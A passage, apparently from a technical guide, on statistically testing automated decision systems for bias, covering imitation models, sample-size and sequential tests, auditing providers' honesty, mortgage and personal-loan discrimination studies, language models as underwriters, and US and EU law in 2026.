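This is some evidence that gender was not a major factor, but it doesn't rule out a gap that matters to customers. Suppose women's limits were €500 lower on average, and individual limits had a standard deviation of €5,000. In a bank with equal numbers of men and women, gender would explain only 0.25% of the variation in limits, so removing it would hardly affect the predictions. A tester should therefore report the average gap alongside any such ranking.

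The data consisted of recorded limits, so the rankings probably describe imitations of the bank's model instead of the model itself. Adebayo and Kagal warn that an imitation may misrepresent the original. In Adebayo's simulations, the projection method performed 15% better when it could query the black box directly.

### When an imitation is too inaccurate

An imitation can have high overall agreement with a system and still be unreliable for questions about bias. Suppose an imitation of the invented lender approves 580 people in group a and 510 in group b. It agrees with the lender on 92% of applications, but its approval gap is 7 points, while the lender's is 15.

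A result from Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, shows what to check. If each person's error is the imitation's output minus the system's, then

imitation's gap − system's gap = mean error in group a − mean error in group b.

In the example, the mean errors are −2 and +6 percentage points, a difference that accounts for the missing 8 points. Testers should calculate these errors on records they left out of training. An imitation that cannot reproduce a gap in the system's outputs is too inaccurate to explain that gap.

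Balagopalan and colleagues tested four ways of building imitations on data about income, law students, hospital patients and defendants. Overall agreement with the original model was above 85%, but in the worst case, agreement for one racial group of law students was 21 points below the average. Training methods meant to protect the worst-served group reduced some of these differences but did not eliminate them. Using fewer features makes an imitation easier to read, but it often increased the differences between groups.

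An imitation that passes the check on mean errors can still reproduce a gap for the wrong reason. If the tester's data did not include district, an imitation of the lender could attribute the whole 15-point gap to group membership. Building several imitations can expose uncertainty about the reason. Adler and colleagues built two that predicted COMPAS's low, medium and high ratings with the same accuracy, 63%. Removing race and its traces from the data lowered the accuracy of one by 24 points and of the other by 6.

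Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, recommend reporting a range for how much models rely on a feature such as race. The tester considers every model of a chosen type that predicts the scores nearly as well as the best one, and finds the least and the most that any of them relies on race. They measure reliance as the model's error after scrambling race divided by its error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. They conclude that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models considered relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

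An imitation model can also produce a false finding if it assumes the wrong relationship between an input and the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that COMPAS scores appear to fall with age along a curve, although the documentation describes a straight line. Black defendants in the data were younger on average than white defendants, so a model that assumes a straight line may attribute part of the effect of age to race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race to their most accurate model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race. But as in the bank example, a small change in accuracy can accompany a real difference between groups.

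Rudin and colleagues also reject imitations of COMPAS built from the public data, because COMPAS uses a questionnaire with 137 variables and the public data lack most of the answers. The same objection applies to Tan and colleagues' finding about race, since their own test suggested that inputs were missing. That finding is too weak to support the claim that COMPAS itself penalises Black defendants for their race. Their result for the Chicago police score is much more credible because the imitation closely matched the score.

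A tester with query access can check findings from an imitation by submitting matched applications to the real system. Without query access, the tester should report the findings together with the imitation's error in each group.

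## Sample size, stopping rules and trust in the answers

Every matched application or recorded case takes time, money or part of a limited query allowance. Before collecting any, the tester should work out how many are needed to detect a gap large enough to matter.

### How many people a test needs

The tester first chooses the smallest gap worth finding and a significance level, usually the 5% used in earlier sections. The tester also chooses the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size when it exists. The usual target is 80%. A formula from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, then gives the sample size. For two groups of equal size it becomes

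n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s_a(1 − s_a) + s_b(1 − s_b)] / (s_a − s_b)²

where n is the number of people in each group, s_a and s_b are the approval rates the tester expects, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the z-values for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. To find a gap between 50% and 45%, the tester needs

n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more people to find. Finding a gap between 50% and 40% takes about 385 people per group, but finding one between 50% and 49% takes about 39,200. Unequal groups also increase the number of people needed. If only a tenth of applicants belong to group b and the tester takes applicants as they come, finding the 5-point gap takes about 8,600 people in total instead of 3,120.

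A test that conditions on an outcome needs more people because it can use only those who had that outcome. To detect a gap between true positive rates of 50% and 45%, the tester needs 1,560 people in each group who would repay. At the invented lender, 70% of group a and 60% of group b would repay, so the test needs about 2,230 applicants from group a and 2,600 from group b. Detecting the same gap in false positive rates takes about 5,200 applicants from group a and 3,900 from group b. In an example of predicting people's incomes, Singh and colleagues found that a test of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as a test of selection rates.

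Dividing people by several attributes at once shrinks the groups quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests that European audits may have to cover several thousand. A sample of 3,120 people split into 1,024 groups would leave an average of about three people per group.

Some groups are too small to show a significant gap however badly the system treats them. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants, including all four members of a small group. This would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. The group needs at least five members for a significant result, or at least 14 if the lender refuses 80% of all applicants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) maps such limits for different group sizes and refusal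 rates. A tester who finds nothing in a small group therefore has little evidence of equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that its own method can leave a real disparity in a small group undetected.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If a system treats everyone alike, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. Detecting the gap between 50% and 45% then takes about 2,970 people per group, nearly twice as many as at the 5% level.

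The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. The tester ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/20, and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg reports all four gaps, while Bonferroni reports only the first. Bonferroni is the better choice if each finding could lead to a penalty, and Benjamini–Hochberg if the findings only determine what to investigate next.

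Both corrections require an accurate count of the tests. Cen and Alur point out that tests are hard to count when auditors return to a system repeatedly and use earlier results to decide what to test next. Reusing the same data in later audits also invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

### Gaps larger than a stated limit

In a tolerance test, the tester looks for evidence that the gap exceeds a stated limit, not just that it differs from zero.

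In an earlier example, the limit on the invented lender's gap in approval rates was 10 percentage points. Its actual gap is 15 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so z = (15 − 10)/2.2 ≈ 2.3. If the 2,000 applicants are a random sample of the people the lender serves, this is significant evidence of a violation. However, a new sample of the same size would have only a 62% chance of giving a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,530 people per group, because the tester has to detect the 5 points above the limit instead of all 15.

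Tolerance tests can favour either side when the evidence is weak. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish tests that avoid false accusations from tests that avoid missed violations. The first kind suits a regulator about to impose a fine, and the second suits one deciding which companies to examine more closely.

An equivalence test starts from the presumption of non-compliance described earlier, so a system passes only if the data show that its gap is below the limit. More data therefore make it easier for a fair system to pass, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends the test for large datasets.

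A confidence interval can show whether a system passes a test, fails it or has an inconclusive result. Anterior, which automates the approval of medical treatment, set a limit of 5 points in either direction for gaps in error rates. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) explains that the company finds no meaningful disparity if the 95% interval lies entirely within the limits, and a meaningful one if it lies entirely outside them. The invented lender's 95% interval runs from 10.7 to 19.3 points, so the lender would fail with a limit of 10 points and pass with a limit of 20. The result would be inconclusive with a limit of 15, because 15 falls inside the interval.

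### Testing until the answer is clear

When each query is expensive, a tester may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary test as the data arrive makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* develops a test with stopping rules for this situation. For approval rates p_a and p_b and a limit δ, the hypotheses are

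H₀: |p_a − p_b| ≤ δ (compliance)

H₁: |p_a − p_b| > δ (violation)

After each query, the tester calculates how probable the decisions so far would be under different pairs of approval rates. The statistic compares the best pair that violates the limit with the best pair that complies:

Λ = log(probability under the best violating pair / probability under the best compliant pair)

The tester reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, when the decisions are 16 times as probable under the violating pair as under the compliant pair. It reports compliance if Λ falls to −1.56, when they are about 4.75 times as probable under the compliant pair. The tester keeps querying while Λ is between these values, and the result is inconclusive if the queries run out.

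With a limit of 10 points, the best-fitting violating pair of approval rates for the invented lender is the observed one, 60% and 45%, and the best-fitting compliant pair is about 57.5% and 47.5%. After all 2,000 applications, Λ is 2.54, so the tester would have to continue, although the fixed-sample test above was already significant. If the approval rates stayed the same, the test would stop after about 1,090 applicants per group.

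The researchers tried the test on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They set a limit of 5 points on the difference between men and women and allowed at most 4,000 queries. They ran the test 20 times for each model and type of access. The table gives the average number of queries for one of the models on each dataset, or "inconclusive" where the researchers classed the overall result that way.

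| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult dataset, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California survey, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
| Adult dataset, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

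Using logits cut the number of queries needed to test selection rates by more than half, but logits were worse than decisions or scores for testing true positive rates in the California data. More detailed outputs therefore do not always save queries.

The test is less reliable near the limit because a compliant pair and a violating pair can then fit the data almost equally well. With a true gap of 7.5 points, the test on decisions detected the violation in four of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the other 16. A fixed test on all 3,362 available people was right every time, but the comparison favors the fixed test because the researchers used those same people to define the true gap.

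Wrong results were rare, but the stopping values do not guarantee a particular error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that do. The tester makes a series of bets against the hypothesis that the system complies, starting with a stake of 1. The odds are set so that the stake cannot grow on average if the system complies. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and can stop at any time.

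### Choosing the most informative queries

Some queries reveal much more about a gap than others. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) that selects queries for language models that give scores. It estimates the difference between groups in AUC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The tester needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, then follows these steps:

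1. Query a small starting sample from both groups.
2. Train two substitute models that approximately reproduce all the scores seen so far. Train one to make the difference between groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Query the texts on which the substitutes disagree most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two estimates of the difference are close together.

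In a test on a hate-speech detector that researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA came within 0.02 of the true difference after 144 queries using news-site comments, while a random sample balanced across groups needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which judged people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and the random sample needed 1,748. The reduction was smaller when the researchers accepted an error of 0.05, with 80 queries against 452 for comments and 148 against 212 for biographies.

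The researchers counted queries until the average error fell below the target, which they could do only because they knew the true difference. A real tester would have to rely on the interval between the two substitutes. That interval contained the true difference more than 95% of the time for comments, but less often for biographies, where the substitutes were less like the audited model. Training the substitutes repeatedly also takes a lot of computing power, so BAFA makes most sense when queries are expensive or scarce.

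*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* uses a different kind of query, which contains one person from each group and returns only a comparison of how the system treats them. If a tester sends the invented lender random pairs, the comparison favours group a 33% of the time (0.60 × 0.55) and group b 18% of the time (0.40 × 0.45). The difference equals the 15-point gap in approval rates. When both people get the same decision, the tester does not learn whether it was an approval or a refusal, which helps keep the model confidential.

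The tester uses the answers to learn a bias probe, a function that predicts these comparisons from people's details. The tester queries the cases on which the remaining candidate probes disagree. The tester can also use the probe to find where the gaps are largest, for example among people with several previous arrests.

After 1,000 queries, this method generally had a much smaller error than direct estimation from individual decisions, although reconstructing the whole model could reduce the error almost to zero. The experiments compare accuracy at a fixed number of queries, so they don't provide a figure comparable to BAFA's 41-fold reduction in queries on comments. In a comparison with an earlier active method on recidivism data, the errors were about 0.00002 and 0.00005, which is too small a difference to matter in practice.

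### Whether a test can show the absence of bias

Some specialists in software testing argue that black-box tests can prove bias but never disprove it, because nobody can try every possible input. They are usually right if disproving bias means showing that a system has no biased cases at all. Suppose a tester changes the applicant's group on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. At 95% confidence, the decision could still depend on the group for up to 0.3% of applicants, or 3,000 in a million.

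Some forms are short enough to test completely. The earlier form with twenty yes-or-no questions allows about a million different applications, and a tester with unlimited query access could submit each one once for each group. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input and every pair of decisions matches, the tester has proved that changing the group never changes the decision. The software could still disadvantage a group through proxies.

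The argument does not hold for the claim that a gap in a defined population is below a limit, which a tester can support with a random sample and an equivalence test. If a lender approves 50% of both groups, showing with 80% power that the gap is below 5 percentage points takes about 1,710 people per group. If the true gap is 4 points, it takes about 31,000 per group. Such a result can be wrong, as can a statistical finding that a gap exists.

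A passing result applies only to the population, measure and system version tested. A lender can have a gap below 5 points between men and women overall and still treat older women much worse than older men. A summary that states the limit on the gap, the groups, the period and the confidence level is therefore better than "We found no bias".

### Whether the answers come from the system in use

A provider may answer testers differently from ordinary users, either deliberately or because the test runs on a different version of the system. A larger sample does not fix this, so testers need independent checks, particularly when an intermediary submits the queries.

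Testers can check the official answers against decisions they have collected independently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, suggest including cases for which the auditor already has an answer, for example from the provider's public service. If 5% of the official answers are false and the provider cannot recognise any of 50 such check cases, the chance that at least one exposes a false answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the provider has a 50% chance of recognising each check case, the chance of exposing a false answer falls to 72%.

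Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the test cases in a larger set. The provider answers the entire set, and a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read selected answers without revealing which ones. The provider does not have to change its model, but a regulator would probably have to compel it to take part.

For language models whose parameters are public, testers can check whether a company is serving the model it claims. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one response from the company's service with several from a trusted copy of the model. The tester ranks the company's response among the others by score. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company could route unusual ones to the genuine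 model.

Several auditors can also pool their evidence. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the system with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of people in each group and the number of favourable decisions in each. The auditors should add up these counts before calculating a gap, rather than average their separate gaps. In the earlier district example, an auditor with only northern applicants and another with only southern applicants would each find no gap. The average of their gaps would be zero, but their combined counts would give the true overall gap of 15 points.

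Pooling lets a dishonest auditor submit false counts. To reduce this risk, Biswas and colleagues collect the counts in rounds, limit how much each auditor can contribute to a round, and give less weight to auditors whose new counts are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In their experiments, this prevented moderately and very unfair models from passing even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair models were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict. The method assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate.

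An authentic answer can become out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that users may not receive the system described in compliance documents. Some companies let customers choose a fixed version of a language model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that customers have no practical way to verify that the version stays the same. The paper proposes regular statistical checks on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which can reveal even small changes.

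*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that organisations using another company's model use a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit when the provider announces a change. They should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules so that they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Repeat tests need a correction for multiple comparisons too. If an auditor runs an independent test on a fair system every quarter at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years is 46%. The auditor can check an alarm with a fresh sample before accusing the provider, or use an anytime-valid test from the start.

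## Testing credit decisions

With real loans, the lender, regulators and the public each see different records, so they can run different tests.

| Tester | What the tester can see | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Inputs, scores, decisions and borrowers' repayments, but race only for mortgages | Outcome, threshold and profit tests, calibration among borrowers, paired tests of its own software, experimental approvals |
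| Regulator | The lender's records on demand, plus confidential mortgage data with credit scores | Most of the same tests, and comparisons between lenders |
| Public | Mortgage applications with race, income, debts, decision and price, but no credit scores or repayments | Comparisons of decision rates and prices, regressions with incomplete controls |

The public data come from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires many US lenders to report each mortgage application. No other kind of credit has public data as detailed. Public records are planned for small-business lending, but in May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for refusal from them, so outsiders will be able to compare approval rates but little else.

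Outsiders who run paired tests of lenders usually stop at the enquiry stage, before submitting matched applications, because knowingly making a false statement on an application to a US bank is a crime.

### Who gets a mortgage

Most American mortgage lenders run applications through automated underwriting software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, supply much of this software. The software does not receive the applicant's race. It returns a recommendation, and the lender makes the final decision.

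Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential HMDA records of about 9 million applications, which contain both the automated underwriting system's recommendation and the lender's decision. Credit scores, debts and other recorded risk factors explained most of the large racial gaps in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

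A regression alone cannot show whether such a remainder is discrimination or omitted-variable bias, but the software's recommendations can help distinguish them. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded details, lenders refuse 2 percentage points more of group b than of group a, and the software recommends refusing 1.5 points more. The software is not given applicants' race, so its 1.5-point gap must come from other information in the file that the researchers' data lack. The lender has that information too, which leaves about half a point to attribute to the loan officer. In the real data, unrecorded risk factors accounted for at least some of the remaining gap, and Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment played a smaller part in refusals than earlier research had suggested.

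This test measures credit decisions against the underwriting software, so if the software gives too much weight to a factor that happens to disadvantage Black applicants, the test counts the resulting refusals as justified. The test therefore provides good evidence about loan officers but weak evidence about the software.

### What borrowers pay

Lenders can also discriminate through prices. A tester who finds that Black borrowers pay higher interest rates has to rule out higher credit risk as the reason, which normally requires credit or repayment records. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found another way to rule this out.

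When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac buys a mortgage, it takes over the risk of default and charges the lender a fee. The fee depends mainly on the loan's position in a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value), so two borrowers in the same cell cost the lender the same in credit risk. If one pays a higher rate, default risk is a poor explanation, although the lender keeps some risk because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can return a loan that broke its rules.

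Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The published estimate of the total cost is more than $450 million a year. An early draft put it at $765 million, a figure that still circulates. On loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were about as large at online lenders as at other lenders, so taking the loan officer out of the process did not remove the difference.

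The design fits US law closely. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending. It cites a 2008 ruling in which a Massachusetts court rejected "market forces" as a reason for charging African American borrowers more. Under that standard, a lender could not defend charging some borrowers more on the grounds that they are unlikely to shop around.

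### Rates, points and menus

An interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can usually get a lower rate by paying discount points upfront, each equal to 1% of the loan. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in points offset racial gaps in interest rates on FHA loans. Minority and white borrowers faced the same schedule of rates and points but tended to choose different combinations.

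Adding points to the regression as a control seems like the obvious remedy. Zhang and Willen (2021) explain in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* why it can fail. Suppose a lender offers everyone this menu:

| Points paid upfront | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00% |
| 1 | 6.70% |
| 2 | 6.60% |

Everyone in group a chooses one point and pays 6.70%. Half of group b chooses no points and half chooses two, so group b also pays one point on average, but its average rate is 6.80%. A linear regression that controls for points shows group b paying 0.10 percentage points more, even though both groups had the same menu. This error arises because the second point lowers the rate by less than the first.

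The error can also hide discrimination. If the lender adds 0.10 to every rate on group b's menu and the two groups swap habits, both pay an average of 6.80% with one point, so the regression shows no gap.

Zhang and Willen compare the menus of loan options available to each group instead of borrowers' average choices. They measure how much borrowers in one group would gain if they could choose from the other group's menu, whatever their preferences between rates and fees. The measure is still limited because records of completed loans do not show which options a loan officer mentioned.

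### A test based on profit

Coots and colleagues avoid much of the outcome test's infra-marginality problem by comparing groups by the lender's profit instead of by repayment rate. If the lender has priced risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same, so a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk.

Suppose the invented lender makes one-year loans, charges every borrower 20% interest, and gets nothing back from defaulters. In group a, 90% of borrowers repay, so each $100 lent brings back $108 on average, a return of 8%. In group b, 92% repay and the return is 10.4%, so group b is paying too much.

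Now suppose the lender sets prices by score band. To earn 8%, it charges 13.7% in the top band, where 95% repay, and 35% in the next, where 80% do. Both groups return 8%, so the profit test shows no gap. The outcome test still shows one because the groups' repayment rates differ.

Real loans have monthly payments, early repayments and defaults partway through. Coots and colleagues therefore used the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate that makes the repayments' value at the start of the loan equal the amount lent. They calculated it for 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software set every loan's terms without human intervention. The platform had no record of borrowers' race or sex, so it supplied estimates, which the researchers used as weights.

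| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform made less on loans to Black borrowers and to men, which suggests that both groups got relatively good terms.

Coots and colleagues considered two explanations for the gaps other than bias. The first is that lenders want a higher return on riskier loans, and this platform's targets do rise with risk. This would explain the gaps if Black and male borrowers were safer, but the platform had set some of its highest targets for these groups and lost a larger share of the money it lent them, so allowing for risk makes the gaps harder to explain.

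The second is that some groups shop around more and accept only good offers. The researchers used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer. The same groups still earned the platform less.

The most likely cause is a miscalibrated risk score. The platform withheld the score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated it for women. They then checked the platform's actual rates. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This second check is more convincing because it doesn't rely on an imitation of the platform's score. A regulator could also run it, since it needs only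 rates, defaults and some estimate of each borrower's race or sex.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected the calibration. Coots and colleagues estimate that a lender using that model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points, charge them 0.8 points more interest, and raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 points. US law forbids such a model. A lender can keep a score that ignores race and sex but misprices some groups, or look for better inputs that make race and sex unnecessary.

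The test would pass a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly, because refused applicants generate no profits to compare. The race estimates depend on addresses, so some of what the model learned about Black borrowers may be about their neighbourhoods. The profit data also cover only one company's loans in one year.

### Why these findings can all be true

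Robert Bartlett co-wrote two of these studies, one finding that Black borrowers pay too much and the other that they pay too little. The results are easier to reconcile than they look.

The studies cover different decisions. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo tested approvals, but a lender can be nearly even-handed in approvals and not in prices. Bartlett and colleagues tested prices on mortgages where someone else bears most of the default risk. Errors in predicting defaults therefore can't explain the price gap, which leaves the lender's freedom to charge some people more as the explanation. The online platform studied by Coots and colleagues priced default risk directly, so prediction errors matter a great deal there.

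These tests also use different standards. Suppose a lender looks at income and debts, estimates that certain applicants have a 92% chance of repaying, and charges them all 17.4% interest to earn 8%. Among applicants with those finances, members of group a repay 92% of the time, but members of group b repay 90% of the time, so the lender earns only 5.7% on group b. A regression that controls for income and debts would show equal prices, while the profit test would show that group b paid too little for its risk. If more of group b's members have weak finances, a newspaper could also correctly report that group b pays a higher average interest rate.

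The disagreement over mortgage rates is harder to resolve. If minority borrowers pay higher rates because they pay fewer points, part of the measured gap is the price of paying less upfront. Whether that part counts as discrimination depends on why they chose to pay fewer points, and none of these datasets records the reason.

### The Wells Fargo case

In 2022 Bloomberg used the public HMDA data to compare refinancing decisions at large lenders. Wells Fargo had approved 47% of the applications that Black homeowners completed in 2020 and 72% of those from white homeowners, for an impact ratio of 0.65. Borrowers sued, and the cases became a proposed class action in federal court in California.

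On 5 August 2025 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) reports that the plaintiff had concentrated on the gap in refusals and had not presented evidence, common to the whole class, that Wells Fargo caused it. The court did not decide whether the bank had treated the applicants fairly.

Chernin and colleagues work for Cornerstone Research, which supplies expert analysis for lawsuits, and they argue for caution about statistics. They picked ten lenders at random from the 168 with at least 10,000 observations in 2024. For each lender, they ran one regression with race alone, one that added the ratio of debt to income, and one that included the other useful items in the public data. The gap in refusals between Black and white applicants generally shrank as they added controls, but the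 amount varied widely between lenders. At all ten, a larger share of Black than white applicants had debt payments of at least half their income. A ranking of lenders by their raw gaps, the easiest kind for a newspaper to produce, therefore partly reflects differences between the lenders' applicants.

Chernin and colleagues put a lot of weight on R-squared, the share of the variation in decisions that a regression explains. Even the fullest regression explained at most 56%, and the Bhutta study explained 39.8% with the confidential data. They treat the unexplained part as room for omitted-variable bias. It does leave room for such bias, but it doesn't show that any exists. Missing information biases the result only if it differs between the groups after the controls. In the earlier example, where the invented lender approved 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners, income explains only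 25% of the variation in decisions, yet the regression correctly finds a group gap of zero. A defendant who wants to dismiss a gap should have to name the missing factor and show that it differs between the groups after the controls.

Both versions of the HMDA data omit some relevant factors, such as past bankruptcies and whether an applicant answered the lender's requests for documents. Bank examiners therefore use regression to decide where to look, then read a sample of loan files, which contain the reasons for each refusal and how much help each applicant got. A tester can do the first step with public data, but the second requires the lender's files. A plaintiff has to get these through the court, and a journalist usually can't get them at all.

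### Language models as loan officers

Testers can give a loan application directly to a language model, so access is not a problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications and asked several models whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially when the credit score was low or the loan was risky.

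Varying the credit score lets testers express the racial gap in credit-score points, a unit lenders understand. If a model's approval rate rises by one percentage point for every 15 points of credit score and falls by 8 percentage points when the applicant is Black, then being Black lowers the chance of approval as much as losing 120 points of credit score. Bowen and colleagues found a gap of roughly that size for approvals, and one equivalent to about 30 points for interest rates.

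Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in rates. This remedy looks less dependable than it did in 2024, because Karvonen and Marks found that a similar instruction stopped working in hiring once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The instruction may also fail when a bank's prompt includes its policies and risk limits.

The newest results are more favourable. Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 tests, which included lending, found no significant gaps between groups but could not rule out a penalty when models rank loan applicants. The two studies also tested different things. Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race outright, whereas a lender's software is more likely to receive a name or an address. The improvement may be real, may come from models detecting an obvious test, or may be partly due to the difference in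 method.

### The law in late 2026

For most of the past half-century, a gap in approvals or prices could start a federal case against a US lender even without evidence of intent. The CFPB had already stopped bringing cases on that basis before July, when its amended Regulation B dropped disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Black-box tests seldom provide such evidence. A paired test in which only the applicant's race changes comes closest, but most of the studies above would not qualify.

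The courts may overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others challenged it in Washington on 27 May 2026, before the Massachusetts suit of October. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical tests for discrimination, so they have a commercial stake in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may side with the agency, because the credit statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

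The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage borrowers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to withdraw its rules on how to prove such claims and leave the question to the courts. That would make cases less predictable but would not overturn the ruling. Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule* reports that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has also repealed its fair-lending rule. Because the Supreme Court's ruling stands, a private plaintiff can still use a gap in mortgage prices like the one Bartlett and colleagues measured. Federal law gives much weaker support to a claim based on a gap in personal loans, such as women's overpayment on the online platform.

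Federal policy has also turned against programmes meant to narrow the gaps. The new rule stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. Wells Fargo has faced scrutiny for approving too few Black applicants. HUD is now investigating it over its efforts to expand homeownership among households of colour, and a group of states wrote to the bank in November to oppose the investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

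Several states are keeping the older standard. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, maintain that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful, and they list loans among the areas covered. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing. A national lender would be unwise to stop measuring its gaps while states that are among its largest markets can still penalise it for them.

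EU directives already forbid indirect discrimination, the nearest equivalent of disparate impact, by race or sex in services. The EU AI Act also classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of this high-risk software will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Lenders will have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

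Two provisions of the Act matter especially to testers. The first lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they cannot find and correct bias without it. This makes it easier to test for bias against groups that are not recorded in the data. The second lets the public bodies that protect people's rights request a technical test of a system if its documents don't show whether it has violated those rights.

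## Testing recidivism scores

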